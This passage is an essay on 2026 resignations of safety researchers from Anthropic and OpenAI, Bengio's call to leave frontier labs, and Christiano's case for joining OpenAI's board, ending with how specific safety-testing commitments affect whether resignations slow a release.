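Some employees have resigned to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development (Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026)). He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the company's current models low-risk.

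By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company produced the documents outsiders depend on. But readers can't tell from a complaint about culture which sentence in a system card to doubt. A regulator would need specific documents or testimony to act on it.

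On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest for people whose presence makes a company look safer than it is. A well-known safety researcher can reassure customers, legislators and new recruits without the power to delay anything. Research meant to make models safer may also make them easier to sell. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety, and expected his association with OpenAI to keep him from discussing the companies honestly.

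Christiano (2026) shares much of the critics' alarm. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimates the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. But he argues that developers can do a great deal on their own, such as improving safeguards, slowing down and sharing evidence about risk, and he hopes to help OpenAI do so. He also wants the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which does not require trusting him.

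Bengio's advice seems too general, because the people it addresses have very different amounts of power. Christiano sits on a committee that can halt a release, and his seat would otherwise probably have gone to someone less worried. The researchers whose objections delayed GPT-6.1 Astra could raise them only because they worked at OpenAI. Auditors also need knowledgeable employees to interview, and someone who has left can't report tests the company skips later. A researcher whose managers repeatedly ignore her warnings has much less reason to stay. She may do more good by taking her evidence to the attorney general and then working for an outside evaluator or a regulator, both of which need people who know how the companies operate.

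Whether mass resignations would slow a company down depends partly on how specific its commitments are. Suppose 20 people need four weeks to run the tests in a safety framework, and 15 of them resign. The remaining five would need 16 weeks. If the framework names the tests and requires them before release, the company has to wait, hire replacements or publicly weaken its rules. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the company can launch on schedule after whatever tests five people can finish in four weeks.
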